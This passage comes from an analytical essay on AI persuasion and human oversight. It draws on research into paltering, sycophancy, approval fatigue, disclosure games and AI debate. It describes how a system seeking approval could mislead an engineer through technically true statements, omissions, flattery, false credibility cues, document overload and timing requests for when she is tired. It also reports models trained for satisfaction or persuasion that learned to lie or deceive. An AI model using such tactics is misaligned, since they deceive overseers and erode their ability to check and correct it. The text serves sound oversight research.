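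The survey calls for some caution because doubts have arisen about data in other papers by one of its authors, Francesca Gino. Her co-authors on many projects have since reported who collected the data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth says he doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

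In one of the other studies, people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. An honest answer gave the seller a 30 per cent chance of a sale. Some participants could choose to lie instead, for an 80 per cent chance, and 55 per cent of them did. Others could choose to palter, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Paltering gave a 60 per cent chance, but 71 per cent of this group chose it.

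People apparently give up some profit to avoid lying. An optimizer that considers only its chance of success would lie, for an 80 per cent chance. If lying were forbidden, it would palter (mislead with true statements) for a 60 per cent chance rather than answer honestly for a 30 per cent chance.

In a real conversation, paltering may be closer to lying in its effect. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each negotiate the sale of a property with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land worth more. When the students asked about the plans and the buyer told the truth, the lowest price the students would accept averaged $53.6 million. It fell to $45.2 million when the buyer falsely claimed to be building homes, and to $46.5 million when the buyer paltered, with true statements such as that the firm had only ever developed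 residential property. Paltering therefore lowered the price by about 85 per cent as much as lying did.

If approval works the same way, most of the gain from distortion requires no false statements. This pattern seems weaker in AI persuasion, at least for conspiracy theories, where a truth constraint removed more of the effect. Even so, the constrained model still raised belief by 4.6 points.

Once the students learned the buyer's real plans, they rated palterers' honesty at 3.0 out of 7 and liars' at 2.3, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated truthful buyers at 6.0. In an online version of the negotiation, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8. Palterers seem to judge their honesty by whether their words were true, while their targets seem to judge it by the false impression those words created. An engineer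 who found out about the 4 a.m. test would probably trust the system little more than if it had made the test up, even though it had followed the company's rule.

The online version also included buyers told to answer the question accurately, directly and without lying. Only 51 per cent did. Another 20 per cent paltered and 6 per cent lied, and most of the rest never faced the question. Buyers told to palter failed to reach a deal 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those told to be honest. The buyers told to palter made 16 per cent more on the deals they closed, but counting the failures, they earned no more than the other group.

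Liang and colleagues found that training two small Llama models with rewards for customer satisfaction made their paltering more frequent and more harmful to customers' decisions. The models worked in a simulated shop, where they had information about the products and the customer could see only the price. Outright lying also increased. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one of the models claimed the product had it 68 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The experiment didn't penalize lying, so it can't show that paltering replaces lies when lying is forbidden. The Old Bailey prosecutors come a little closer to showing this, because they gave up coercion more readily than distortion when they faced penalties.

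### How much flattery achieves

A rule against lying also permits most flattery, and people tend to like an AI that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI, which flattered and agreed with them, or a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They also rated its responses 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

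Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a more accurate AI can get less approval. They had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, either unmodified or with one of three sets of instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up right 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the unmodified model and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. But the participants rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the unmodified model. Its instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement.

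Flattery can therefore earn the overseer's approval directly when that approval is a rating, as it often is in training. But in the server system the engineer has to approve a proposal, and the evidence that flattery helps with this is much weaker. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinions in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because even one-sided advice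 contained information they hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent expected such an AI to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but it still didn't make people's choices more extreme than those of people without AI. Its users also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

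Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer a sycophantic AI to one that isn't sycophantic, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with an even more sycophantic one. Both results make sense if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. Naveed and Fain also found that their two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users most of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of flattery people like best. If so, an overseer has less reason to fear ever-increasing flattery, but the amount that wins the most approval is still well above zero.

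The engineer's first reaction also affects how useful flattery is to the server system. If she is inclined to approve the change, agreeing with her might be enough, without the system ever mentioning the lost orders. If she is inclined to refuse, the system can compliment her expertise, but it can't just agree with her and has to give her a reason to change her mind.

### Judging influence by its results

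An overseer could judge messages by how they change people's views, instead of trying to list every misleading kind of message. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions before and after they study balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. If talking to an AI changes people's views in a similar way, that is some evidence that the AI's influence is benign.

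Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four earlier polls and had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, either about some of the proposals or, in a control group, about travel. Discussing the proposals shifted average opinion in ways that correlated with the shifts in the polls, while talking about travel did not. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations didn't. The researchers think sycophancy might explain this, since people with opposing views are less likely than a model to tell each other what they want to hear, but they did not test it.

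The company could apply the same idea to the server system. It could have a panel of engineers spend a day studying and debating the database change, then compare their verdict with that of engineers who had read only the system's request. If 80 per cent of the second group approved the change but only 30 per cent of the panel did, the request would have gained 50 percentage points of approval that it would not have received from informed engineers. The gap would appear whether the system had used omission, framing or flattery, even if every sentence was true. A panel for every request would be too expensive, but the company could check a sample.

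Hewitt and colleagues advise against training a model to match the polls, because it might lead people to the same conclusions by very different means. A system rewarded for agreeing with the panel could learn to flatter the engineer into the right answer. They also point out that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and a difference would then count in its favour. And the polls aren't perfectly neutral, because experts choose what goes into the briefings.

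### Honest systems and over-strict rules

The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies to systems that search for the most advantageous message they can get away with. A system that has learned honesty as a general disposition doesn't search this way. It mentions the lost orders because the engineer would want to know about them, and it would do so even without a rule against lying, so forbidding lies doesn't lead it to look for a substitute.

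Current models show some signs of such a disposition. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o under a truth constraint abandoned its side in about one conversation in seven, although it could have kept arguing within the rule by paltering. Naveed and Fain's accuracy instructions also had broad effects. The unmodified model accepted the user's framing of a situation without question in 50 per cent of its responses, compared with 20 per cent for the accurate version. But the disposition was far from complete, as the accurate version still tended to praise a piece of work more when the user claimed to like it.

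A disposition to be honest may also be hard to preserve. The accurate version got the lowest satisfaction ratings, so training on such ratings would tend to make it less accurate. The Old Bailey prosecutors that had learned from honest examples mostly went back to fabricating once their reward depended only on persuasion. An honest disposition is therefore a good reason to doubt that the argument applies to a system the company has stopped training on approval, but a weaker reason if the system is still in training.

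Very strict rules, on the other hand, penalize good explanations too. The full documentation for the database change might run to 300 pages, and the engineer has ten minutes. If the system is penalized for every omission, it is safest sending her all 300 pages, with the lost orders mentioned on page 212. A three-line summary that includes the lost orders omits far more but informs her much better. The company would do better to penalize only omissions that would probably change her decision. It could test for these by telling her afterwards what the request left out and asking whether she would still approve.

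The company could also specify what every request must contain instead of what it must not. A short form could ask for the expected benefit, the worst plausible outcome, and what the system tested and under what conditions. To complete it truthfully, the system would have to reveal that its power-cut test took place at 4 a.m. with no orders coming in. The form leaves the system less room to search for a misleading message, but it could work badly for an unusual change whose main danger doesn't fit any of the questions.

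## How the overseer's attention and prior trust change the price

Even a truthful and complete request informs the engineer only if she reads it, and reading takes effort. Her effort depends partly on how clearly the system writes and partly on how much she already trusts its proposals. If she trusts it enough, the system may not need to explain anything to get her approval.

### Explaining and reading

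Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, treat communication as a joint effort by the sender to explain and the receiver to understand. They give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute learns almost nothing from the proof and has to judge the theorem by its author's reputation. If she has more time, knows more mathematics or is given a better-written proof, she can judge the theorem itself.

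Their model fits the server case well. If the engineer approves the change, the system gains s. The company, whose interests she represents, gains r_H > 0 if the change is sound and r_L < 0 if it isn't. If she refuses, both get zero. Before reading anything, she thinks the change is sound with probability α, so α measures her prior trust. The system puts effort x into explaining and she puts effort y into reading, each between 0 and 1. She understands the explanation with probability xy, so neither's effort helps if the other makes none.

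An explanation that she understands tells her whether the change is sound. In this model, then, explanation can't mislead, and it corresponds to honest argument. If she doesn't understand it, she has only α to go on. Approving unread is worth αr_H + (1 − α)r_L on average, which is positive when α is above

α* = −r_L / (r_H − r_L).

Below α*, she refuses unless the explanation convinces her. Above it, she would approve without reading.

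For example, let s = 1, r_H = 1 and r_L = −1, so that α* = 0.5, and let the two efforts cost x³/3 and y³/3. (The paper assumes that the marginal cost of effort goes to infinity as effort approaches 1. These simpler costs don't meet that assumption, but the efforts here stay below 1 anyway.) Suppose the system doesn't know whether the change is sound for the company.

When α is below 0.5, the system wins approval only if the change is sound and the engineer understands the explanation, which has probability xyα. The system chooses x to maximize xyα − x³/3, so x² = αy. The engineer chooses y to maximize xyα − y³/3, so y² = αx. Together these give x = y = α. (It is also stable for both to do nothing, but Dewatripont and Tirole select the outcome that is better for both.)

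At α = 0.4, both efforts are 0.4. The engineer understands with probability 0.16 and approves with probability 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064. At α = 0.6, she would approve without an explanation, and one could only lead her to reject. The system therefore explains nothing, and approval is certain.

| Prior trust α | Effort on each side | Chance she understands | Chance she approves | Unsound share of approvals | Average value to the engineer |
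|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 16% | 6.4% | 0% | 0.043 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 24% | 11.8% | 0% | 0.078 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 49% | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0.200 |

More trust can leave the engineer less informed and worse off. When α rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the value of the decision to her falls by three quarters, and it doesn't recover until α reaches about 0.54. The system's payoff never falls as trust rises. Real engineers probably don't have such a precise threshold, so the change would be more gradual. The system would still have less reason to explain itself to an engineer who usually says yes.

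### Approving a change and carrying it out

The explanation disappears only because the engineer can approve a change without understanding it, which Dewatripont and Tirole call supervisory decision-making. In executive decision-making, the receiver has to understand the message to act on it, as a chess player has to understand a coach's lesson. If the engineer had to make the database change herself, the system would have to explain it to her, however much she trusted the system. At α = 0.51, both efforts would then be 0.51, and the decision would be worth 0.088 to her instead of 0.020. When α is above about 0.56, she would be better off approving changes unread, because she would lose more from the effort and the failed explanations than from the occasional bad change.

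A company can create some of this need to understand without making its engineers do the work. Dewatripont and Tirole note that a decision becomes more executive when the receiver must be ready to defend it to a board or to colleagues. They also cite experiments in which people thought harder about a message when they expected to explain it to a friend, and less hard when they shared the evaluation with others. If the engineer has to explain the change to a colleague before it goes live, the system might therefore give her a better explanation. Adding a second and third approver might have the opposite effect if each relies on the others to read it.

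### When the system knows whether its proposal is sound

The server system may well know whether lost orders can be recovered. In the model, a system with this knowledge explains only sound proposals, since an engineer who understood an unsound one would refuse it. It also explains them more thoroughly, because it knows she will approve any she understands. With the same costs and α = 0.4, its effort is 0.74 and hers is 0.54. She now understands and approves 40 per cent of sound proposals instead of 16 per cent, and still approves no unsound ones.

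Above the threshold, there can be two stable outcomes. In one, the engineer approves everything unread, as before. In the other, she treats a proposal she can't understand as probably unsound, so the system has to explain its sound ones. At α = 0.6, the second outcome is worth 0.24 to her after subtracting the effort of reading, compared with 0.20 for approving everything unread. It remains worthwhile for her up to an α of about 0.63.

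An overseer can make honest argument necessary by refusing what she doesn't understand, as long as the system expects her to refuse. In the model, however, a system with an unsound proposal has no way to win her approval, whereas a real system could try to gain her trust instead.

### Cues

A cue is information about the speaker's credibility rather than the matter being decided. If the system tells the engineer that none of its last fifty changes caused a failure, she learns nothing about power cuts, but her α may rise. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that cues are usually less work to communicate than substance.

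In their model, a cue can increase or reduce explanation. A favourable cue that leaves α below the threshold leads both sides to make more effort, because the engineer expects reading to be more worthwhile. An unfavourable cue leads both to make less. A cue that lifts α above the threshold eliminates explanation.

How much a cue is worth to the system depends heavily on the engineer's starting α. In the worked example, raising α from 0.40 to 0.45 increases the chance of approval from 6.4 to 9.1 per cent, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the chance from 11.8 to 100 per cent. At 0.49, the best explanation is worth 0.078 to the system after subtracting its effort. A cue that takes α just past 0.5 adds 0.92 to that, before subtracting the small effort of sending it.

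The cues in the paper are always true, and only a more trustworthy sender can show a favourable one. The model doesn't cover false cues, so applying the argument to them is an inference. If the engineer believes a false claim that the security team has reviewed the change, it should raise her trust as much as a true one would, and the system doesn't have to get a review. An optimizer indifferent to how it wins approval would then have the strongest incentive to manipulate her when she was nearly ready to approve the change without reading it.

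But false cues, like other lies, stop working on an engineer who expects them, and then true cues stop working too. The company could keep true cues useful by showing the review status from its own records and telling engineers to disregard anything the system writes about its credentials.

### Too much to read

A system can also exploit limited attention by sending more than the engineer has time to read. Dewatripont and Tirole mention managers who bury sensitive issues in minor information when reporting to the board, and patent attorneys who cite many loosely related patents so that a hurried examiner misses the closest ones. Sending almost nothing would take less effort but would look suspicious.

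They sketch a model of this with illustrative numbers. The engineer has time to read only one document. Eight in ten proposals are sound. Half of all proposals can be understood from one document, and the other half need two. The system can tell which proposals are sound and how many documents each needs. It sends one document for a sound, simple proposal, and the engineer reads it and approves. For an unsound proposal it always sends two, whether or not both are needed. When two documents arrive, the engineer can't tell whether the proposal is complicated or bad. Out of ten proposals, four are sound and complicated and two are unsound, so the odds are two to one in favour. She therefore approves whenever she receives two documents, and every unsound proposal gets through.

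If she had time for two documents, she would catch them all. If only six proposals in ten were sound, the odds would be four to three against a two-document request being sound, and she would refuse it. Overload therefore works only on an overseer who already trusts the system fairly well.

### Central and peripheral routes

Dewatripont and Tirole based their treatment of cues on the work of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who distinguish two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the relevant arguments, which requires motivation and ability. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. The peripheral route often takes less effort, but the central route changes attitudes more effectively and for longer.

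The server system may gain little from lasting persuasion, because it needs the engineer to agree only until the change goes live. A system that needs her approval every week would gain more from the central route.

In the experiments that Dewatripont and Tirole summarize, the quality of the arguments mattered most when the issue was personally important to the listener, and the expertise of the source mattered most when it wasn't. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive but did not have this effect on weak ones, presumably because a distracted listener misses flaws as well as merits. It therefore takes more effort to persuade a tired or interrupted engineer with an honest argument, while a bad argument works no less well. A system that could choose when to send its requests would have a reason to send sound ones when the engineer is alert and unsound ones when the engineer is tired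 or distracted.

Cues also had more effect when they came before the message, so a system that mentions its record would do best to open with it. But cues can take effort to judge too. An anthropologist can quickly assess another anthropologist's CV, but an economist would have to find out which journals matter.

### How often people approve without reading

Data on coding agents suggest that many overseers spend very little effort on each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it asks them to approve. The high approval rate for individual steps doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, since most are probably harmless.

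Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The company published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live shop.

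Developers describe their own habits as more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. As the model would predict, 57 per cent said that trusting the tool or its maker made them more likely to approve, though they may have meant that they approved after reading.

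They also look more closely when the stakes are higher. About 77 per cent said they did so for requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The model predicts this too. If the loss from a bad approval is 99 times the gain from a good one, α* rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the engineer should read the request unless she is almost certain it is good. A system trying to get approval without being read would therefore try to make a risky step look routine.

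People with no software background can be more selective when requests are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved 40 per cent of these and 94 per cent of the actions the task required, taking about eight seconds per decision. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88 per cent of the time, but an unrequested public post about the user's travels only 21 per cent of the time. Unwanted actions were also frequent, which may have kept people more alert than a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones would.

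Asking less often may not make people more careful. Another 35 participants first set their own rules for four kinds of action, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that still reached them. The rules may not have caused the difference, because Yan did not randomly assign all of these participants to the group and their rules affected which requests they saw.

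The design of the request also limits how much attention helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in real products show a bare one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks ordinary but allows any code in the file to run. Of the 290 reports it analysed, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do. In the model's terms, x is close to zero in such a request, so even a careful reader learns little.

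More detailed requests help reviewers, but they take longer to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that looked harmless only because the reviewer couldn't see the earlier steps. In one, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

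| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two displays contained identical facts and differed only in how clearly they presented them. The clearer display seems to have reduced unsafe approvals and reading time, although the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the sender's effort made the reviewer's effort more effective, as it does in the model. But a separate monitor would have to produce this display, since an agent trying to win approval has no reason to make a forbidden consequence stand out.

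### Short warnings

A company could also try to make its engineers more attentive by warning them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning a few sentences long in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

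In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second they discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against their starting view. Without a warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the model's side. Across the two experiments combined, the warning reduced this shift by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). A warning that also told people which side the model would take did no better than the general one.

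The researchers got the figure of one half by calculating a percentage reduction for each topic and then averaging the percentages. Averaging the reductions in points instead gives about 2.1 points, a quarter of 8.4. The warning had an effect either way, but the study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured political attitudes, not approvals. An engineer who saw the same warning above every request might also stop noticing it.

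A longer lesson also seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants acted as a language model going through training, while the rest watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards certain hotels. The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, though the result was only just statistically significant. The paper also cites earlier findings that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't reliably make it less persuasive. A label shows who wrote the message but, unlike the warning and the lesson, doesn't give people a reason to question it.

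A warning helps honest argument only if it weakens manipulation more than it weakens good reasons. Orchinik and Rand did not compare these two effects. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken the lesson were less likely to give, whether to the charity or to the AI that had no cause. Among those who did give, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity on average ($72 against $63) and less to the other AI ($43 against $61). These averages cover only the people whom the AI had persuaded, and the lesson itself affected who they were, so the difference may not reflect better judgement.

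In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the effect of a warning would depend on whether it changes people's trust or how critically they read. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, so their warning may have worked by making people read more critically. More critical reading would help honest argument at any level of trust.

If a warning instead lowers α, it helps only an engineer who was approving changes without reading them. In the worked example, if α falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the system has to explain its changes to her, and she stops approving unsound ones. A further fall to 0.3 cuts her chance of understanding an explanation from 20 to 9 per cent, so honest argument becomes even less likely to succeed. If she can't check what the system tells her, her doubts may also lead it to invent evidence, as the sceptical juror's doubts did in the Old Bailey experiments.

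## How the overseer's ability to check claims changes the price

The engineer's doubt protects her better when she can check what the system tells her. If she can run the power-cut test herself, inventing a result becomes a risky way for the system to win her approval. Checking also helps against a system that never says anything false, because once she can rely on what it says, she can draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

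### What silence reveals

Economists study this in disclosure games, where a sender can withhold facts but can't misstate them. The idea goes back to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom's example is a salesman who earns more commission the more a customer buys. He can keep quiet about his product's faults, but he can't lie, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration.

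Suppose a database change is worth 2, 5 or 8 to the company, and each value is equally likely. The system has logs that prove the actual value, and it can show them to the engineer, who can verify them. The higher she estimates the value, the more servers she installs the change on. The system's objective is to maximize that number, so it benefits from a high estimate.

If the system never proved anything, the overseer's best estimate of a change's value would be the average, 5. A system with a change worth 8 would then do better to prove it. Once she expects that, she infers that an unproven change is worth either 2 or 5, which average 3.5, so a system with a change worth 5 also does better to prove it. Only the worst change then goes unproven, so she assumes any unproven change is worth 2. Milgrom calls her attitude extreme scepticism, and the system's best response to it is full disclosure.

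This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a ban on lying leaves plenty of room for omission. But the argument requires that the engineer can verify claims, knows that the evidence exists, and treats its omission as bad news. Proof must also be easy for the system to provide. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

| What goes wrong | Which values the system proves | Her estimate if it proves nothing |
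|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 and 5 | 2 |
| Proof costs the system 2 points | 8 | 3.5 |
| Half the time, the system has no evidence | 8 and 5, when it can | 4.25 |
| She reads nothing into silence | 8 | 5 |
| She can't verify any claim | None | 5 |

In the second case, a system with a change worth 5 would gain only 1.5 points by proving it, so it offers no proof. The engineer then overrates the worst change and underrates the middling one. If the system had to give up 5 points to prove a change, it would prove nothing.

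In the third case, the overseer can't tell a system that is hiding a bad result from one that hasn't run the test yet, so a system with a change worth 2 gets an estimate of 4.25 by withholding its result.

An overseer may also not know what to ask about. According to *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a seller is less likely to disclose a product's possible harms when fewer of its customers have heard of them. If the engineer has never thought about power cuts, even truthfully telling her that the risk is small could lower her opinion of the change.

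If the overseer can't verify anything, the system will rate every change an 8, and she will ignore the rating and score every change a 5. Compared with full disclosure, a change worth 8 loses 3 points and a change worth 2 gains 3. Checking therefore rewards honest argument for sound proposals by as much as it penalizes unsound ones.

People seem to be much less sceptical than the theory requires. In the property negotiations described earlier, paltering worked nearly as well as lying, even though a fully sceptical seller would have assumed that a buyer who avoided the question had something to hide.

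A company can make up for this with a rule that a request without a power-cut result counts as having failed the test. The engineer then doesn't have to be suspicious herself. But the rule covers only tests that somebody thought to require, and it counts against good changes that nobody has had time to test.

### Why costly lies produce exaggeration

Real overseers can usually verify some claims but not all, so lying carries some penalty but is still possible. Kartik describes a scale that runs from lies with no penalty to lies with a penalty so large that nobody tells them. Between these extremes, senders almost always exaggerate and listeners correct for it.

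A simplified version shows why. A change can be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the system states a value. The system gains 4 for each point of the engineer's estimate and faces an expected penalty of e² for overstating the value by e points. If she accepted the stated value, overstating would gain the system a net 4e − e², which is highest at e = 2, so it would describe a change worth 5 as a 7.

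The engineer soon learns to subtract 2, but the system would now do worse by going back to the truth. If it called the change a 5, she would take it for a 3, and the system would lose 8 while avoiding only 4 in penalties. So it keeps exaggerating and incurring penalties, even though she is no longer fooled. A new engineer who hasn't learned to subtract would be misled.

The scale stops at 10, which causes a further problem because the system has no room to exaggerate the value of the best changes. If all values are equally likely, it describes every change worth more than about 6.8 as a 10, so the engineer can't tell a 7 from a 10, although she can still tell a 3 from a 4.

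More checking reduces both the exaggeration and the bunching at the top. If she checks four times as many claims, the expected penalty rises to 4e². The exaggeration falls to half a point, and only changes worth more than about 9.2 get described as a 10. Kartik proves that some bunching remains however large the penalty for lying, although it becomes very small.

He also finds that when lying is moderately costly, a decision-maker can do better by keeping the decision than by handing it to the better-informed party. In earlier models where lying was free, this was true only when the two parties wanted very different things. A company that can check claims therefore has more reason to keep its engineer in charge.

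### What an opponent adds

The engineer could also get help from a second AI that gains when she rejects the change. If this opponent joins the earlier disclosure game with the same evidence as the system, and each loses 2 points by proving a value, the system proves an 8 because that raises her estimate by 3. The opponent proves a 2 because that lowers her estimate by 3. Neither proves a 5, so she takes silence to mean 5 and is right every time.

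When rival parties report to the overseer, she doesn't need to be sceptical or know what evidence exists, because any important fact helps one side or the other. Small facts can still go unreported. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that when reporting takes resources, rival parties typically never reveal everything. In some cases, the decision-maker can do better by barring one of them from reporting.

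In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed overseeing an AI by having an opponent argue against it, with each debater rewarded only for persuading the human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty would be the best way to win.

Suppose the argument for the database change has 1,024 steps and one of them is false. The engineer can't check them all. But an opponent who knows where the error is can say which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the engineer has one step to check.

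Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to describe this advantage. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

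"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could identify a digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed it showed a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Neither debater could invent a pixel, so the experiment tested selective use of evidence, not fabrication.

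### Debates about stories

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. When the judges were language models, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent.

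Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. The Old Bailey experiments had given some reason to fear the opposite, because a prosecutor with no opponent learned to invent confessions. Here the debaters had opponents, but being able to check quotations probably helped the judges too. Software marked quotations that matched the story, so the judge could trust those short pieces of evidence without reading the rest of the story.

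The models are now old. The judges' ignorance was also artificial, since they could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. An engineer, by contrast, may have all the documentation for a database and still not understand it.

A later experiment is less reassuring about what debaters learn. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the model fixed and evolved its instructions. They started with 35 short instructions of seven kinds, including rational argument, flattery and deception. The instructions competed in debates about stories, again with a judge that saw only the transcript. After each generation the researchers discarded the less successful half of each kind and had a model write variations on the rest. (For one kind, deliberately bad persuasion, they kept the worst.)

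In one run with 10 questions and a small model, the strategies that won more debates also tended to lead to more accurate judgments (correlation 0.89). But in another example run, deception overtook rational argument in the last two of 20 generations. These results are compatible because the researchers measured the judge's accuracy in debates where both sides used the same strategy. If both sides deceive equally well, the side with the right answer may still have an advantage.

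Reedi and colleagues also evolved strategies that were rewarded when the judge got the answer right. On new questions, the strategies evolved for persuasion usually did about as well as these or better. But they conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can reward deception. Debate may therefore give the engineer more right answers without making the debaters more honest, which would be a problem if she ever had to rely on one debater alone.

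### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving procedure works only if the opponent knows where the error is. It fails when a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find, a problem Barnes and Christiano (2020) described in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*.

The judge then has no good option. If she accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an answer, debaters can use it to defeat every long argument, including correct ones, but if she doesn't accept it, the dishonest argument wins. Exposing a lie now takes more work than telling it, and debate was supposed to achieve the reverse.

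Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this problem by replacing the search for the flaw with probabilities, as a worked example shows. One debater, the prover, makes the case, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability.

Suppose the prover's argument has 100 steps and exactly one must be false, but nobody can find it. The honest estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold, and the estimator treats them as independent, it gives the conclusion a chance of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the false step.

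The prover could challenge one step and insist that it is certainly true. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is true, and the estimate of 0.99 was too low by 0.01. In the remaining case the step is false, and the estimate was too high by 0.99. These errors cancel on average, so a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is gains nothing by challenging.

The same arithmetic shows why the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator can be only 99 per cent sure of each, the conclusion's probability is again 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would be about 90 per cent. The estimator may be unable to judge this difference of less than one percentage point per step.

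This problem is less serious if important truths can usually be supported without such fine distinctions. A case for the database change that rests on five steps, each 99 per cent certain, is still about 95 per cent certain. But some mathematical proofs and safety cases may need hundreds of steps, with no other way to reach the conclusion.

### AI systems as overseers

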